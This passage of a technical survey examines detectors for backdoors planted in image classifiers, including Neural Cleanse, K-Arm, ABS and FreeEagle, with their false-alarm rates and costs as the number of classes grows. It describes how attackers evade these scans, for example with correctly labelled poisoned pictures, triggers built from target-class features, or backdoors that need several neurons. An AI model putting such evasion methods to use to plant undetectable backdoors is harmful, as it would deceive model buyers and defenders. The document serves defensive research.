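The pairwise detector wrongly flagged 38% of scans on CIFAR-10, though it had flagged none of the 25 clean CIFAR-10 models in the original experiments. The two studies shared two researchers but used different networks, so a false-alarm rate from one kind of network may not hold for another. The number of comparisons doesn't explain the pattern. The detector flagged more than half of the scans of traffic-sign models, which have 1,806 pairs, but none of the scans of TinyImageNet models, which have 1,560. Ten models per dataset is a small sample, but a gap that wide must have another cause. The most likely one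 is how much the classes resemble each other, since several German speed-limit signs differ only in their number.

### Natural triggers

Natural triggers occur even in models nobody has tampered with. They reflect something the network has learned, so they usually reappear when the defender repeats the scan, whereas accidental extremes, caused by an unlucky choice of clean pictures or a quirk of the optimiser, may disappear. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds, and note that an attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger.

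Backdoors that arise without tampering are common in normally trained models. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 such models and found 315 of these natural backdoors, which covered many types of input change besides small patches. An alarm about one may be useful to a defender who wants to know whether a model is safe to run, but it will lead a defender who is checking for tampering to accuse an honest supplier.

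Trigger size alone is a poor way to tell planted triggers from other triggers. In Liu and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model, the smallest trigger has a size of 24 and makes the model classify cats as dogs. In a model with a planted backdoor from "automobile" to "airplane", the planted trigger has a size of 21, but so does the trigger from "ship" to "airplane", and the one from "frog" to "bird" has a size of 23. More classes bring more pairs like these. ImageNet's roughly 120 dog breeds alone make more than 14,000 source-target pairs.

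In the clean model, changing "dog" to "cat" takes a trigger of size 33, not much larger than the 24 for "cat" to "dog", whereas in the backdoored model, going from "airplane" back to "automobile" takes 48. K-Arm checks for this asymmetry. Other detectors correct the size for pairs that the model already confuses without a trigger, but Xiang, Miller and Kesidis warn that a model may rarely confuse two classes even when they are very similar.

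### Comparing the trigger with the classes it connects

Liu and colleagues propose checking which features a trigger uses. A trigger that turns cats into birds is probably natural if it works by adding bird features, and probably planted if it relies on features characteristic of neither cats nor birds. Inverted triggers usually look like noise to a person, so the proposed method, symmetric feature differencing, compares features inside the network.

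An image network turns each picture into a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where particular patterns occur. The method takes clean cat pictures and copies with the inverted trigger added. It then searches for the smallest set of feature maps that, when swapped between the two groups, also swaps their classifications, so that the network classifies the triggered pictures as cats and the clean ones as birds. Trying every set would take too long, so the method gives each map a weight between 0 and 1 and finds the weights by gradient descent. The result is a mask M₂ of the features the trigger uses. Repeating the search with pictures of cats and real birds gives a mask M₁ of the features that naturally separate the two classes.

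The method treats the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

sum of min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 × the smaller of sum(M₁) and sum(M₂)

where min takes the smaller of the two weights for each feature map. Even if the overlap is too small, the trigger passes as natural if each mask can do the other's job with more than 80% accuracy. The model counts as clean only if all its triggers are natural. Swapping in both directions matters because some natural triggers work by hiding what makes a cat look like a cat and add little that resembles a bird.

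Liu and colleagues tested the method on models from TrojAI, which have 15 to 45 classes, mostly synthetic traffic signs. They added the method to *Neural Cleanse* and to ABS, an earlier scanner that selects likely targets by stimulating individual neurons. The results below are for patch triggers.

| Scanner and TrojAI round | Clean models flagged, without and with the check | Backdoored models caught, without and with the check |
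|---|---|---|
| ABS, round 2 | 218 and 19 of 552 | 254 and 198 of 276 |
| ABS, round 3 | 208 and 46 of 504 | 235 and 200 of 252 |
| ABS, round 4 | 355 and 53 of 504 | 137 and 105 of 143 |
| *Neural Cleanse*, round 2 | 332 and 73 of 552 | 180 and 127 of 252 |

The starting figures for ABS are high partly because Liu and colleagues let it accept large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors. Round 4 was worse because it supplied only two to five clean pictures per class, and a scanner can easily find a meaningless change that works on so few.

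The check removes most false alarms but also discards 56 of the 254 real backdoors that ABS caught in round 2. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common backdoors are. If 10 models in 1,000 have one, ABS at its round 2 rates would flag about 400 models, 9 of them correctly. With the check, it would flag about 41, 7 of them correctly. The second list is far more useful to a buyer who has to investigate every alarm.

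An attacker can try to defeat the check by building the trigger from features of the target class. Liu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, using pieces of a dog picture as triggers to make models classify images from other classes as "dog". They detected all ten backdoored models when the piece covered 80 or 120 pixels, eight at 160 pixels and five at 200. They argue that the 200-pixel trigger is barely an attack, since it made even clean models classify 70% of pictures as dogs.

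With more classes, accuracy is a harder problem for the check than speed. The check takes about 12 seconds per trigger, so if 0.1% of the pairs in a 1,000-class model needed checking, the 999 triggers would take a little over three hours, which is negligible next to the scan. But in TrojAI, ABS passed on an average of only 8.5 triggers per model. If the check misjudged just 1% of natural triggers, 999 of them would produce about ten false alarms, so the second stage would have the multiple-comparison problem too.

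### Suppressing the features of the target class

Yang and colleagues intervene earlier, during the inversion. In any model, a trigger can push pictures towards "truck" by making them look more like trucks. Only a backdoor lets a trigger work in a way unrelated to how trucks look. Their method, class subspace orthogonalisation, penalises triggers that rely on the target class's normal features, so triggers for untampered classes should have to grow while the backdoor's stays small.

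For each class, the method uses about ten clean pictures to learn a mask over the features in the network's last convolutional layer, the last stage that produces feature maps. It looks for features that are enough to recognise the class when the network keeps only those, and without which the network fails to recognise it. During inversion towards t, it then adds a penalty to the detector's usual objective:

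new objective = usual objective + λ · C

C is the average cosine similarity between the features of the triggered picture and the masked features of real pictures of class t, with negative values counted as zero. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A C of zero means the trigger shares no visual features with the target class.

The penalty reduced the pairwise detector's false alarms from 38% to 28% on CIFAR-10 and from 58% to 34% on traffic signs. For *Neural Cleanse*, the rate fell from 38% to 26% on traffic signs and from 90% to 72% on TinyImageNet, but rose from 28% to 30% on CIFAR-10. Most of these rates are still too high for a buyer who wants to rely on a single scan. The best results came from adding the penalty to a detector called MMBD, which looks for an input that maximises the gap between one class's logit and the next highest.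 With the penalty, MMBD wrongly flagged 4% of scans on CIFAR-10, 14% on traffic signs and 12% on TinyImageNet.

Unlike Liu and colleagues' check, the penalty usually improved detection as well. For example, it helped *Neural Cleanse* catch 96% of single-pair backdoors with a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, up from 78%. MMBD with the penalty still caught at least 90% when the trigger was made from pieces of a dog's face.

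A more careful attacker can evade MMBD with the penalty more often. It detected 96% of the CIFAR-10 models that Yang and colleagues poisoned with a small patch for a single class pair. When they also put the patch on pictures of other classes and left those labels correct, as the TrojAI teams did, detection fell to 70%. With three of these correctly labelled pictures for every mislabelled one, it fell to 46%. Detection was 40% against an attack that trains the network to represent triggered and clean pictures alike. Yang and colleagues tested no model with more than 43 classes.

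### Where more classes help

Extra classes also have advantages, such as a larger sample of normal behaviour. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis criticise *Neural Cleanse* for judging the suspicious class against only K − 1 others, which is nine on CIFAR-10. Their pairwise test has 81 reference values on CIFAR-10 and 1,764 on the traffic signs. With so many values, the defender can estimate the middle of the distribution precisely but must still extrapolate to estimate the far tail.

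More classes can also make the backdoor stand out more. Wang and colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the picture on YouTube Face, but only up to 18% on handwritten digits. They explain that with more classes, an overlay for an untampered target has to override more kinds of picture and must be larger, so a larger planted trigger can still look small by comparison. Only the scan by target gets this benefit, because in a pairwise scan each trigger has to override just one source class, however many others the model has.

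Having more classes could even help a detector that requires two searches to agree, because chance agreement becomes rarer. Two random picks would agree 10% of the time with ten classes and 1% of the time with a hundred. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) train small add-on sets of weights for each class and measure how easily the network accepts them. They do this once with real pictures and once with synthetic ones, and each round produces a candidate target class. On 89 backdoored models, the two rounds agreed 69.7% of the time, and when they did, the candidate was the true target in 98.4% of cases.

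On a clean model, the two rounds might still agree more often than chance would suggest if the same unusual class stands out in both. Two pairwise scans using different clean pictures could also agree for this kind of reason. An extreme result that arose by chance would rarely recur in the same pair out of 999,000, but a natural trigger between two breeds of dog would turn up in both scans.

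## Shortlisting after partial optimisation

A defender can save time by starting the inversion for every candidate but finishing only a few. Wang and colleagues noticed that the optimiser finds a rough version of a trigger in its first few steps and spends most of the remaining time refining it. If the rough triggers already indicate which classes will end up with small triggers, the defender can shortlist those classes and drop the rest. The true target may be among the dropped classes, so the shortlist needs high recall, meaning a high probability that it includes the true class or class pair.

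*Neural Cleanse* shortlists candidates once. After every round of optimisation, K-Arm, the detector of Shen and colleagues, selects the next candidate to optimise, without permanently excluding the others.

### A single cut in *Neural Cleanse*

Wang and colleagues tried the shortcut on their backdoored YouTube Face model, whose 1,283 classes take 5.2 hours to scan in full. After every iteration they ranked the classes by mask size and compared the 100 smallest with those from the previous iteration. From about the tenth iteration, around 80 classes were on both lists, and most of the changes were near the bottom of the list. Their rule stops this first stage once the overlap has stayed above 50 for ten iterations, which for this model happened after about ten iterations. The true target's rank settled at about the twelfth iteration.

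They then ran the full inversion for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and for another 100 picked at random. The random classes show how large masks normally are. Without them, the defender would have to compute the anomaly index from the shortlist alone, where the median mask size is far too low because every class has a small mask.

| YouTube Face, one backdoored model | Full scan | Shortlist |
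|---|---|---|
| Time | 5.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Anomaly index of the true target | 3.91 | 3.92 |
| Clean classes wrongly flagged | 23 | 9 |

The drop in false alarms may be a warning that shortlisting can miss a true target. The true target's index hardly changed, which suggests that the random sample gave about the same median and MAD as the full set of classes. In that case the threshold was also about the same, and most of the 14 classes that were no longer flagged the second time were probably not on the shortlist. Their masks would have been abnormally small after a full inversion but unremarkable after ten iterations. A true target whose mask shrank as slowly at first would also have been left off the shortlist. This is an inference, since borderline classes can also cross the threshold from one run to the next.

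A random list of 100 classes would include the target only 7.8% of the time, so the early ranking clearly contained useful information about this model. But one success is little evidence about recall in general. Wang and colleagues also used shortlists on the two backdoored VGG Face models and flagged the true target in both. Even if recall were only 37%, three successes out of three would happen 5% of the time.

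All three backdoors were all-to-one. Even a full scan by target tends to miss source-specific backdoors, so a defender looking for those would have to shortlist class pairs instead.

### What it costs to start every inversion

The first stage on YouTube Face took 35 minutes, or 1.6 seconds per class, and the second took 44 minutes, or about 13 seconds for each of the 200 classes. In general, if w is the time for a partial inversion and F the time for a full one, a scan of n candidates with m on the shortlist and r in the random sample takes

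n × w + (m + r) × F

Shortening the shortlist does not reduce the first term. Even if the defender finished no inversions, the YouTube Face scan would take 35 minutes, so this method can be at most about nine times as fast as the full scan. Scan time also grows with the number of classes at the same rate as before. At 1.6 seconds each, starting the model's 1.6 million class pairs would take about 31 days, compared with the hypothetical 278 days for finishing them all.

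The shortlist would probably also have to be longer for pairs than for classes, because a list of 100 contains 7.8% of the classes but only 0.006% of the pairs. Shortlisting the same share of pairs would mean finishing 128,000 inversions, which would add about 22 days at 14.6 seconds each.

### Choosing again after every round

Shen and colleagues illustrate the weakness of a single cut with a TrojAI model that has 14 classes and an all-to-one backdoor. The competition allowed about 600 seconds per model, enough to finish five classes. After ten steps, the trigger for the true target was still much larger than most others, so the cut removed that class. In another model, the target's trigger was larger than many others until the fifth round and only later became noticeably small.

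K-Arm is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler playing slot machines with unknown payouts must divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In K-Arm, each "arm" is a candidate and each play is one round of trigger optimisation. The candidates are every target class and every source-target pair, so a classifier with K classes has K² candidates, which is 196 for 14 classes and a million for 1,000.

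In each round, the optimiser works on one candidate until it finds a trigger that succeeds on at least 99% of the pictures and is smaller than that candidate's previous trigger. If it finds none within ten passes through the pictures, the round fails. K-Arm begins with a warm-up of two rounds for every candidate. In each later round, it works on the candidate with the highest score with probability 0.7, and otherwise picks one at random. The search stops when a trigger is small enough or the time runs out. K-Arm reports a backdoor if the L1 norm of the smallest trigger's mask is below a fixed limit, which Shen and colleagues set at 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet models.

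The score combines how fast the trigger has been shrinking with how small it is now:

score = (first size − current size) ÷ time spent + β ÷ current size

"First size" is the size of the candidate's first working trigger, and β is 100,000. Suppose candidate A's trigger has shrunk from 5,000 to 3,000 in ten seconds, and candidate B's has shrunk from 2,500 to 2,400 in the same time. A scores 200 + 33 = 233, and B scores 10 + 42 = 52. K-Arm therefore works on A next, although a cut by size would rank B above A. If A makes no progress for another 100 seconds, its score falls just below B's, and K-Arm switches to B.

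The first term matters most early on, when all triggers are large. The second matters more later, because it grows to 333 for a trigger of size 300 while the average rate of shrinkage declines.

Shen and colleagues print the formula with the subtraction in the first term reversed, which makes the term negative whenever the trigger has shrunk. This looks like a slip, because they call the term the rate of size reduction and treat a high rate as a sign of the true target. The formula given here follows their description. With the printed sign, A would score −167 and B would score 32, so K-Arm would abandon the candidates that were improving fastest.

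The balance between the two terms seems to matter little in small models. Shen and colleagues varied β from 100 to 1,000,000 on 40 TrojAI models, and accuracy was stable. The score depends almost entirely on the rate of shrinkage when β is low and mostly on size when it is high, so either signal alone may be enough for models with up to 25 classes.

### How much random choice helps

Random draws can still select a true target that had a poor early score. With n candidates, the probability of drawing a given one at random in any round is 0.3 ÷ n. That is about once in 17 rounds for the five classes of a TrojAI round 1 model, once in 3,300 rounds for 1,000 candidates, and once in 3.3 million rounds for the 999,000 class pairs of an ImageNet model. Before the warm-up, K-Arm can also filter out candidates based on their logits on clean pictures. This cuts the 1,000 ImageNet classes to 20, so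 each remaining class is drawn at random about once in 67 rounds.

Each random draw also gives a candidate only one round of optimisation. Suppose a trigger takes 50 rounds to finish, the figure Shen and colleagues use as an example for TrojAI round 1. After the warm-up, the true target still needs 48. If its score never became the highest, random draws among 1,000 candidates would take 160,000 rounds on average to provide those 48, whereas a full scan of all 1,000 takes 50,000. In practice, a few draws of the true target might shrink its trigger enough to make its score the highest, but even the first of those draws would take thousands of rounds on average.

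Shen and colleagues argue mathematically that K-Arm should finish the true target sooner than a full scan. If p is the probability that the target has the highest score and R the number of rounds its trigger needs, the expected number of rounds is

2n + (R − 2) ÷ (0.7p + 0.3 ÷ n)

With 1,000 candidates, R = 50 and p = 0.5, this gives about 2,140 rounds, nearly all of them warm-up. The argument relies on p being the same in every round, but for a target with a slow start, p is close to zero at first, and the formula then gives 162,000 rounds. With many candidates, K-Arm therefore depends almost entirely on the score becoming informative early, just as the single cut depends on the early mask sizes. K-Arm does have the advantage of using the masks' rate of shrinkage as well as their size.

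### Comparing the two directions of a pair

The scheduler by itself cannot tell a planted trigger from a natural one, since both shrink quickly. For class pairs, K-Arm therefore has a version that also inverts a trigger in the opposite direction and ranks pairs by the ratio

score of (s,t) ÷ score of (t,s)

The ratio should be close to 1 for a natural trigger between similar classes and much larger for a planted trigger, because the attacker's shortcut works only from s to t. In one clean TrojAI model, Shen and colleagues found small triggers in both directions between two similar road signs. The trigger that turned the first sign into the second resembled the symbol in the middle of the second. In a backdoored model, a few pixels turned one sign into another, but turning the second back into the first was much harder.

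K-Arm uses the ratio only for class pairs because Shen and colleagues consider this kind of confusion rare when a trigger must work on all classes. With the logit filter, the extra inversions roughly doubled the average scan time on TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, from 138 to 278 seconds.

The check fails if the attacker's source and target look alike. One round 2 model had a backdoor between two signs that differed only in their central symbol. The triggers in both directions shrank at the same pace, so the ratio stayed close to 1 and K-Arm rarely optimised the pair. It spent most of its rounds on another pair, whose trigger never shrank below the limit, and reported the model as clean. An attacker who planted a backdoor in both directions would probably have a good chance of passing the check too.

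### Results on TrojAI models

Shen and colleagues compared K-Arm with the single cut on the 3,231 models from the first four TrojAI rounds that were clean or had patch triggers. For the single cut, they kept three of the five classes in round 1 and the best 20% of classes or pairs in the later rounds. The table gives the share of models each method classified correctly and the average time per model on one GPU.

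| TrojAI round | Classes per model | Single cut | K-Arm, scheduler only | K-Arm with logit filter and two-way check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 71%, 508 s | 90%, 276 s | not run |
| 2 | 5 to 25 | 51%, 3,708 s | 76%, 1,957 s | 89%, 341 s |
| 3 | 5 to 25 | 58%, 3,483 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 91%, 291 s |
| 4 | 15 to 44 | 55%, 3,210 s | 82%, 1,624 s | 89%, 204 s |

In each of the last three rounds, the single cut was less accurate than calling every model clean would have been. By Liu and colleagues' counts for these rounds, about 67% of the tested models were clean in rounds 2 and 3, and 78% in round 4. The single cut misclassified 45% of the models in round 4, but only 22% had a backdoor, so at least half of its errors were false alarms.

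Dropping the true target can explain only part of the low accuracy. In round 1, a full *Neural Cleanse* scan classified 72% of the models correctly, one percentage point more than the single cut. For rounds 2 to 4, Shen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 57% for the full scan, though their detailed results list only its running time, more than eight hours per model. The single cut averaged 55%. On these figures, shortlisting reduced accuracy only slightly, because the full scan was already inaccurate.

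K-Arm's scheduler, with no filter and no two-way check, averaged 79% in the same three rounds. That is 22 points higher than a full scan, which is surprising because K-Arm does less work. Shen and colleagues explain that a full scan keeps optimising clean candidates until some yield small natural triggers, which look like backdoors. K-Arm leaves most clean candidates unfinished, so their triggers stay large. If this is right, much of the gain comes from avoiding false alarms, and it would shrink in a model where many pairs have natural triggers that appear quickly. K-Arm's fixed size limit may also have helped, since comparing a class with only four others, as in round 1, is a weak test.

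Adding the logit filter cut the time from 1,773 to 138 seconds and left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 78%. The two-way check then raised accuracy to 89%. The high figures in the last column therefore come from the scheduler, the filter and the check together, so a comparison of scheduling with a single cut should use the column for the scheduler alone.

### How often the true target comes first

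Accuracy depends on both recall and false alarms, but Shen and colleagues also tracked the true target directly. They sampled 100 backdoored models from each of the four rounds and recorded where the target's trigger ranked by size during optimisation. It was the smallest in 60% to 70% of the models after the warm-up and in about 90% by the end.

They take the first figure as proof that a simple early cut does not work. That goes too far, because the target has to rank first only if the shortlist holds just one candidate. In a model with 20 classes, a cut that keeps the best 20% would retain a target ranked fourth. Such a cut could have a recall well above 70%, but the data on first places do not show how far above.

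The improvement from 60–70% to 90% is better evidence for continuing to choose among candidates. The improvement took a different number of rounds in each set of models, so a defender could not match it by picking one longer warm-up for all models. A warm-up of 20 rounds would also require hundreds of passes through the pictures for every candidate.

In the remaining 10% of models, the target never came first. More scheduling would not fix some of these failures, such as those caused by the pair of similar signs or by the logit filter having already discarded the true pair. Others might come from the optimiser, in which case a full scan could fail too. None of the sampled models had more than 44 classes, so the figures do not show how a target would rank among a thousand classes or a million candidates.

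### Results on ImageNet models

Shen and colleagues ran two tests with 1,000 classes. The first used seven models with all-to-one backdoors, and the second used six with source-specific backdoors. Both also included seven clean models. The single cut kept the best 100 candidates. They also compared against ABS, a scanner that stimulates neurons.

| Method | All-to-one, 14 models | Source-specific, 13 models |
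|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse*, full scan | 71%, 61 hours | did not finish |
| *Neural Cleanse*, single cut | 64%, 12 hours | 54%, 48 hours |
| ABS | 100%, 1.4 hours | 100%, 4.5 days |
| K-Arm, scheduler only | 88%, 5.3 hours | 85%, 24 hours |
| K-Arm with logit filter | 100%, 4 minutes | 85%, 33 minutes |
| K-Arm with filter and two-way check | not run | 100%, 1.1 hours |

With so few models, one verdict changes the accuracy by 7 or 8 percentage points. The single cut's 54% accuracy on source-specific backdoors is seven correct out of 13, and calling every model clean would give the same score. The two-way check raises accuracy from 85% to 100%, a difference of two models. The 88% for the scheduler on all-to-one backdoors cannot be exact, since 12 correct out of 14 is 86% and 13 is 93%. Finding all six source-specific backdoors is encouraging, but a method with a true detection rate of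 only 61% would still find all six 5% of the time.

The times are more informative than the accuracies, because ABS also classified every model correctly but took much longer. For all-to-one backdoors, the scheduler was about 12 times as fast as the full scan. This fits the formula for the scheduler's computation, in which the warm-up makes up most of the total when there are many candidates. The logit filter cut the time by a further factor of 85 by removing most of the warm-up.

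The scheduler's 24 hours for source-specific backdoors are harder to understand. That is less than a tenth of a second for each of the 999,000 class pairs, although the warm-up alone should include two rounds of optimisation per pair. On YouTube Face, with a much smaller network and smaller pictures, the partial inversions took 1.6 seconds per class. The single cut's 48 hours are also less than a fifth of a second per pair. Both methods probably skipped most pairs in some way, but Shen and colleagues do not explain how, so it is unsafe to conclude that partial optimisation can cover every pair of a 1,000-class model in a day.

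### Tests by other groups

The TrojAI organisers ran K-Arm on their own server, on test models that competitors had not been told were clean or backdoored. K-Arm came first in rounds 1 and 3 and second in rounds 2 and 4, taking 201 to 290 seconds per model. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.90 or 0.91 in every round, so a randomly chosen backdoored model got a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one about nine times out of ten. The tests also included triggers that tint the whole picture. The full *Neural Cleanse* scan ran out of time in all four rounds.

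Xiang, Xiong and Li later compared K-Arm with UMD, their own detector. They trained models on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Imagenette, with five kinds of attack per dataset, ranging from all-to-one to all-to-all. Averaged over the kinds of attack, K-Arm detected 74%, 87% and 77% of the backdoored models on the three datasets, while full *Neural Cleanse* scans detected 31%, 42% and 30%. K-Arm was the best of the five existing detectors they tried on each dataset, but UMD did better. Against all-to-one backdoors, K-Arm detected every model on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and 90% on Imagenette.

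This is good evidence that K-Arm's optimisation finds real triggers, especially as it comes from competitors. But Xiang, Xiong and Li set K-Arm's threshold to give an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, using models they knew to be clean or backdoored. A defender normally lacks such models. For *Neural Cleanse* they kept its own outlier rule, which flagged four of the ten clean CIFAR-10 models. The comparison also leaves out the single cut, so it cannot separate the benefit of scheduling from that of a well-chosen threshold.

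K-Arm needs a suitable size limit, which is a practical drawback for a buyer with one unfamiliar model. In tests on 40 TrojAI models, Shen and colleagues found that limits between 300 and 500 worked well, while lower ones made K-Arm miss real backdoors. A mask of size 300 covers 0.6% of a 224-by-224 picture but 29% of a CIFAR-10 picture, so the same limit could not work for both. The public code, PurduePAML's *K-Arm Backdoor Optimization*, has separate limits for different types of backdoor. According to its documentation, the default settings give 90% accuracy on TrojAI round 3, but other types of models may need different settings.

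A buyer without labelled models could estimate the limit from the model itself by finishing the optimisation for a random sample of candidates, as Wang and colleagues did on YouTube Face. Doing this for 100 classes of that model would add about 22 minutes. In a pairwise scan, a sample of 100 pairs would be enough to estimate the typical trigger size, but would give little information about the smallest natural triggers among a million pairs.

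## Shortlisting before any optimisation

Ranking partly optimised triggers requires starting an inversion for every candidate, and a 1,000-class model has 999,000 source-target pairs. But a backdoor also leaves traces in the model's scores on ordinary images, the responses of its internal units and its weights. Several detectors measure these traces, then either invert triggers only for the candidates that stand out or skip inversion altogether.

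### Logits on clean pictures

The training pictures that an attacker relabels as speed limits are ordinary stop signs with a sticker added. The model therefore learns to associate "speed limit" mainly with the sticker, but also a little with red octagons. On a clean stop sign, "stop" still gets the highest logit, but "speed limit" should rank higher than it would without the attack. Shen and colleagues use this effect to remove candidates before K-Arm's scheduler starts.

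The filter keeps a target class if its logit is in the top 25% of classes on at least 65% of all clean pictures. It keeps a source-target pair (s,t) if t is in the top 25% on at least 90% of the clean pictures of s. The second test is necessary for source-specific backdoors because their target may rank high only on pictures of the source class, such as stop signs.

Suppose a defender has ten pictures of stop signs and a sign model with 43 classes, so the top quarter is the first ten places. The ranks below are invented.

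| Target | Rank of its logit on each stop-sign picture | In the top ten | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h limit | 2, 3, 2, 4, 2, 5, 3, 2, 14, 3 | 9 of 10 | kept |
| No entry | 6, 9, 12, 7, 8, 15, 5, 10, 11, 9 | 7 of 10 | dropped |

"No entry" fails the filter even though it ranks in the upper half every time. If the attacker had planted a backdoor from "stop" to "no entry" that left a trace this weak, the filter would have discarded it.

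The test takes very little compute. One pass through the network gives a picture's logits for all classes, so ten pictures per class are enough to test every pair. For 1,000 classes, that means 10,000 passes and no optimisation.

The filter cut the 1,000 ImageNet target classes to 20. It made K-Arm's scans 13 to 85 times as fast on the TrojAI and ImageNet models, with little or no loss of accuracy.

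The thresholds guarantee only a much smaller reduction. Only a quarter of the classes can be in the top quarter for any one picture, and a class must be there for 65% of pictures to pass, so at most 0.25 ÷ 0.65, or 38%, of the classes can pass. At most 28% of pairs can pass, which would still leave more than 270,000 pairs in an ImageNet model. The number that pass in practice depends on how similar the classes are. ImageNet's dog breeds probably rank near the top on one another's pictures, so many of the 14,000 pairs among them could pass. These pairs are also the most likely to have natural triggers.

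Small samples can lower the filter's recall. If a true pair's target ranks in the top quarter on 95% of all source pictures, the pair passes 91% of the time with ten independent pictures. With five, the target has to rank that high on every picture, which happens only 77% of the time. The filter is also little use for models with very few classes. In a five-class model, the top quarter has room for only one class, normally the correct one.

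One experiment supports the causal explanation quite well. In an input-aware attack, the trigger varies from image to image, so no single small overlay reproduces it and the target's inverted trigger is not unusually small. Shen and colleagues tested four backdoored CIFAR-10 models and four backdoored traffic-sign models, along with clean ones. They detected all eight backdoored models with no false alarms, using the logits and a threshold of 70% instead of 65%.

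The results on the source-specific ImageNet models are harder to explain. Their backdoors came from a clean-label attack, which keeps the poisoned pictures' correct labels, so the model never saw a source picture labelled as the target. K-Arm with the filter and the two-way check still classified all six models correctly, so the true pairs presumably passed. Perhaps the signal has more than one cause, or the sources and targets happened to look alike. An attacker can also deliberately lower the target's logit on clean pictures.

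### Stimulating single neurons

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for the backdoor in the network's neurons, which are its internal units. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given picture. The attacker trains the model on the same pictures with and without the trigger, under different labels. Because only the trigger distinguishes the two versions, the network learns it as a strong feature of the target class, probably represented by one neuron or a few. Whenever such a neuron's activation reaches a certain range, the model should predict the target class, whatever else is in the picture.

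ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) tests this by setting activations directly. It runs a clean picture through the network, then varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in its layer at their observed values, and records each class's output. In the paper's illustration, raising a neuron's activation from 20, its value on a clean picture, to 70 lifts the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the model's prediction to "car".

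ABS repeats this with at least one picture from every class and scores each neuron in two steps:

lift for a class = smallest increase in that class's output over all pictures of other classes

score of the neuron = largest lift − second-largest lift

Suppose one neuron raises "speed limit" by at least 8 on every picture and no other class by more than 1, so its score is at least 7. A second neuron raises "speed limit" by 12 but also raises "end of speed limit" by 11, so its score is 1. The second neuron probably represents something the two signs have in common, such as a round shape. Taking the smallest increase across pictures removes neurons that work on some pictures but not others.

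ABS shortlists the highest-scoring neurons and, for each one, searches for an input pattern that drives the neuron into the suspicious range. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the released code examines the ten most suspicious neurons and flags the model if a recovered trigger succeeds more than 88% of the time. The number of searches therefore does not depend on the number of class pairs.

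Stimulating the neurons can still take a long time. As a neuron's activation varies, each class's output follows a line of straight segments, and each further layer can multiply the number of segments by its number of neurons. Calculating this line exactly took Liu and colleagues hours on complex networks, so they sample it and add points where it bends. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the amount of computation as proportional to the total number of neurons. With more classes, each neuron also has to be tested on more pictures.

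Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, and it detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings using one picture per class. ABS has a clear advantage over *Neural Cleanse* when pictures are scarce. On CIFAR-10 models with triggers covering 6% of the picture, *Neural Cleanse* detected about 67% of the backdoors with all 50,000 training pictures and 20% with ten.

ABS did much worse on TrojAI, averaging 69% accuracy over the first four rounds. Shen and colleagues traced one failure to the shortlist. In a round 1 model, the neuron responsible for the backdoor ranked 134th in the stimulation analysis, but ABS tried to recover triggers only from the top ten. Including that neuron would have required more than 13 times as many inversions, and a defender cannot know in advance how long the list needs to be.

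ABS also assumes that one neuron is enough to activate the backdoor. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a backdoor that easily evades ABS. It works only when a picture contains both a yellow triangle and a red square, so several neurons must be active together. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that ABS cannot handle several triggers for the same target. Testing groups of neurons would address the first problem, but the number of groups grows very quickly.

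Liu and colleagues also assume that the trigger works on pictures of any class, which is not true of source-specific backdoors. If the neuron lifts the "speed limit" output only on stop signs, the smallest lift over all pictures may be close to zero. They think ABS could detect some of these backdoors under further assumptions, but they did not design it to.

### Intermediate layers without any pictures

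FreeEagle (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looks for much the same effect as the logit filter but needs no clean pictures. Its premise is that a network's early layers extract features and its later layers weigh them against each other. For a sticker to override a stop sign, the later layers must give the sticker's features priority over the stop sign's. Fu and colleagues expect this to raise the target class's probability slightly when the later layers receive ordinary features of the source class. The difference may be as small as 0.01 versus 0.00001.

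Real pictures vary too much to show this reliably, so FreeEagle constructs an ideal input for each class. It splits the network near the middle, or around the tenth layer in deep networks. For each class, it then uses gradient descent to find intermediate values that the later layers assign to that class with the highest possible probability, while penalising large values. It does this twice and averages the results.

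Passing the K constructed inputs through the later layers gives a table with K rows and K columns. The entry in row s and column t is the probability of class t when the input represents class s, so the table covers every pair. FreeEagle sets the diagonal to zero, averages each column and calculates

index = (largest column average − Q3) ÷ (Q3 − Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the column averages. A backdoor's target should have an unusually large average and therefore give a large index.

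Similar classes complicate this. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the index was 0.96 because the column for "cat" was high, owing to the similarity between cats and dogs. A backdoor from "bird" to "frog" raised the index to 3.68, but one from "dog" to "ship" lowered it to 0.40, because "ship" became a second high column and the largest one no longer stood out. Fu and colleagues therefore measure how far the index lies from a typical clean value, which they set at 1.0 for colour pictures. The clean model then scores 0.04, the bird-to-frog model 2.68 and the dog-to-ship model 0.60. The dog-to-ship model is still suspicious, but much less so than the bird-to-frog model.

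This procedure still uses optimisation, but it optimises for individual classes instead of pairs and uses only part of the network. A 43-class model needs 86 short runs to cover all 1,806 pairs. On an RTX 3090 GPU, FreeEagle took 81 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model and 1,058 seconds for a traffic-sign model, the latter about 25 seconds per class. A different group later measured 1,778 seconds for a 200-class model. At these rates, 1,000 classes would take between two and a half and seven hours.

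| Method of detection | All-to-one backdoors caught | Source-specific backdoors caught |
|---|---|---|
| FreeEagle | 73% to 100% | 70% to 89% |
| ABS | 21% to 73% | 13% to 56% |

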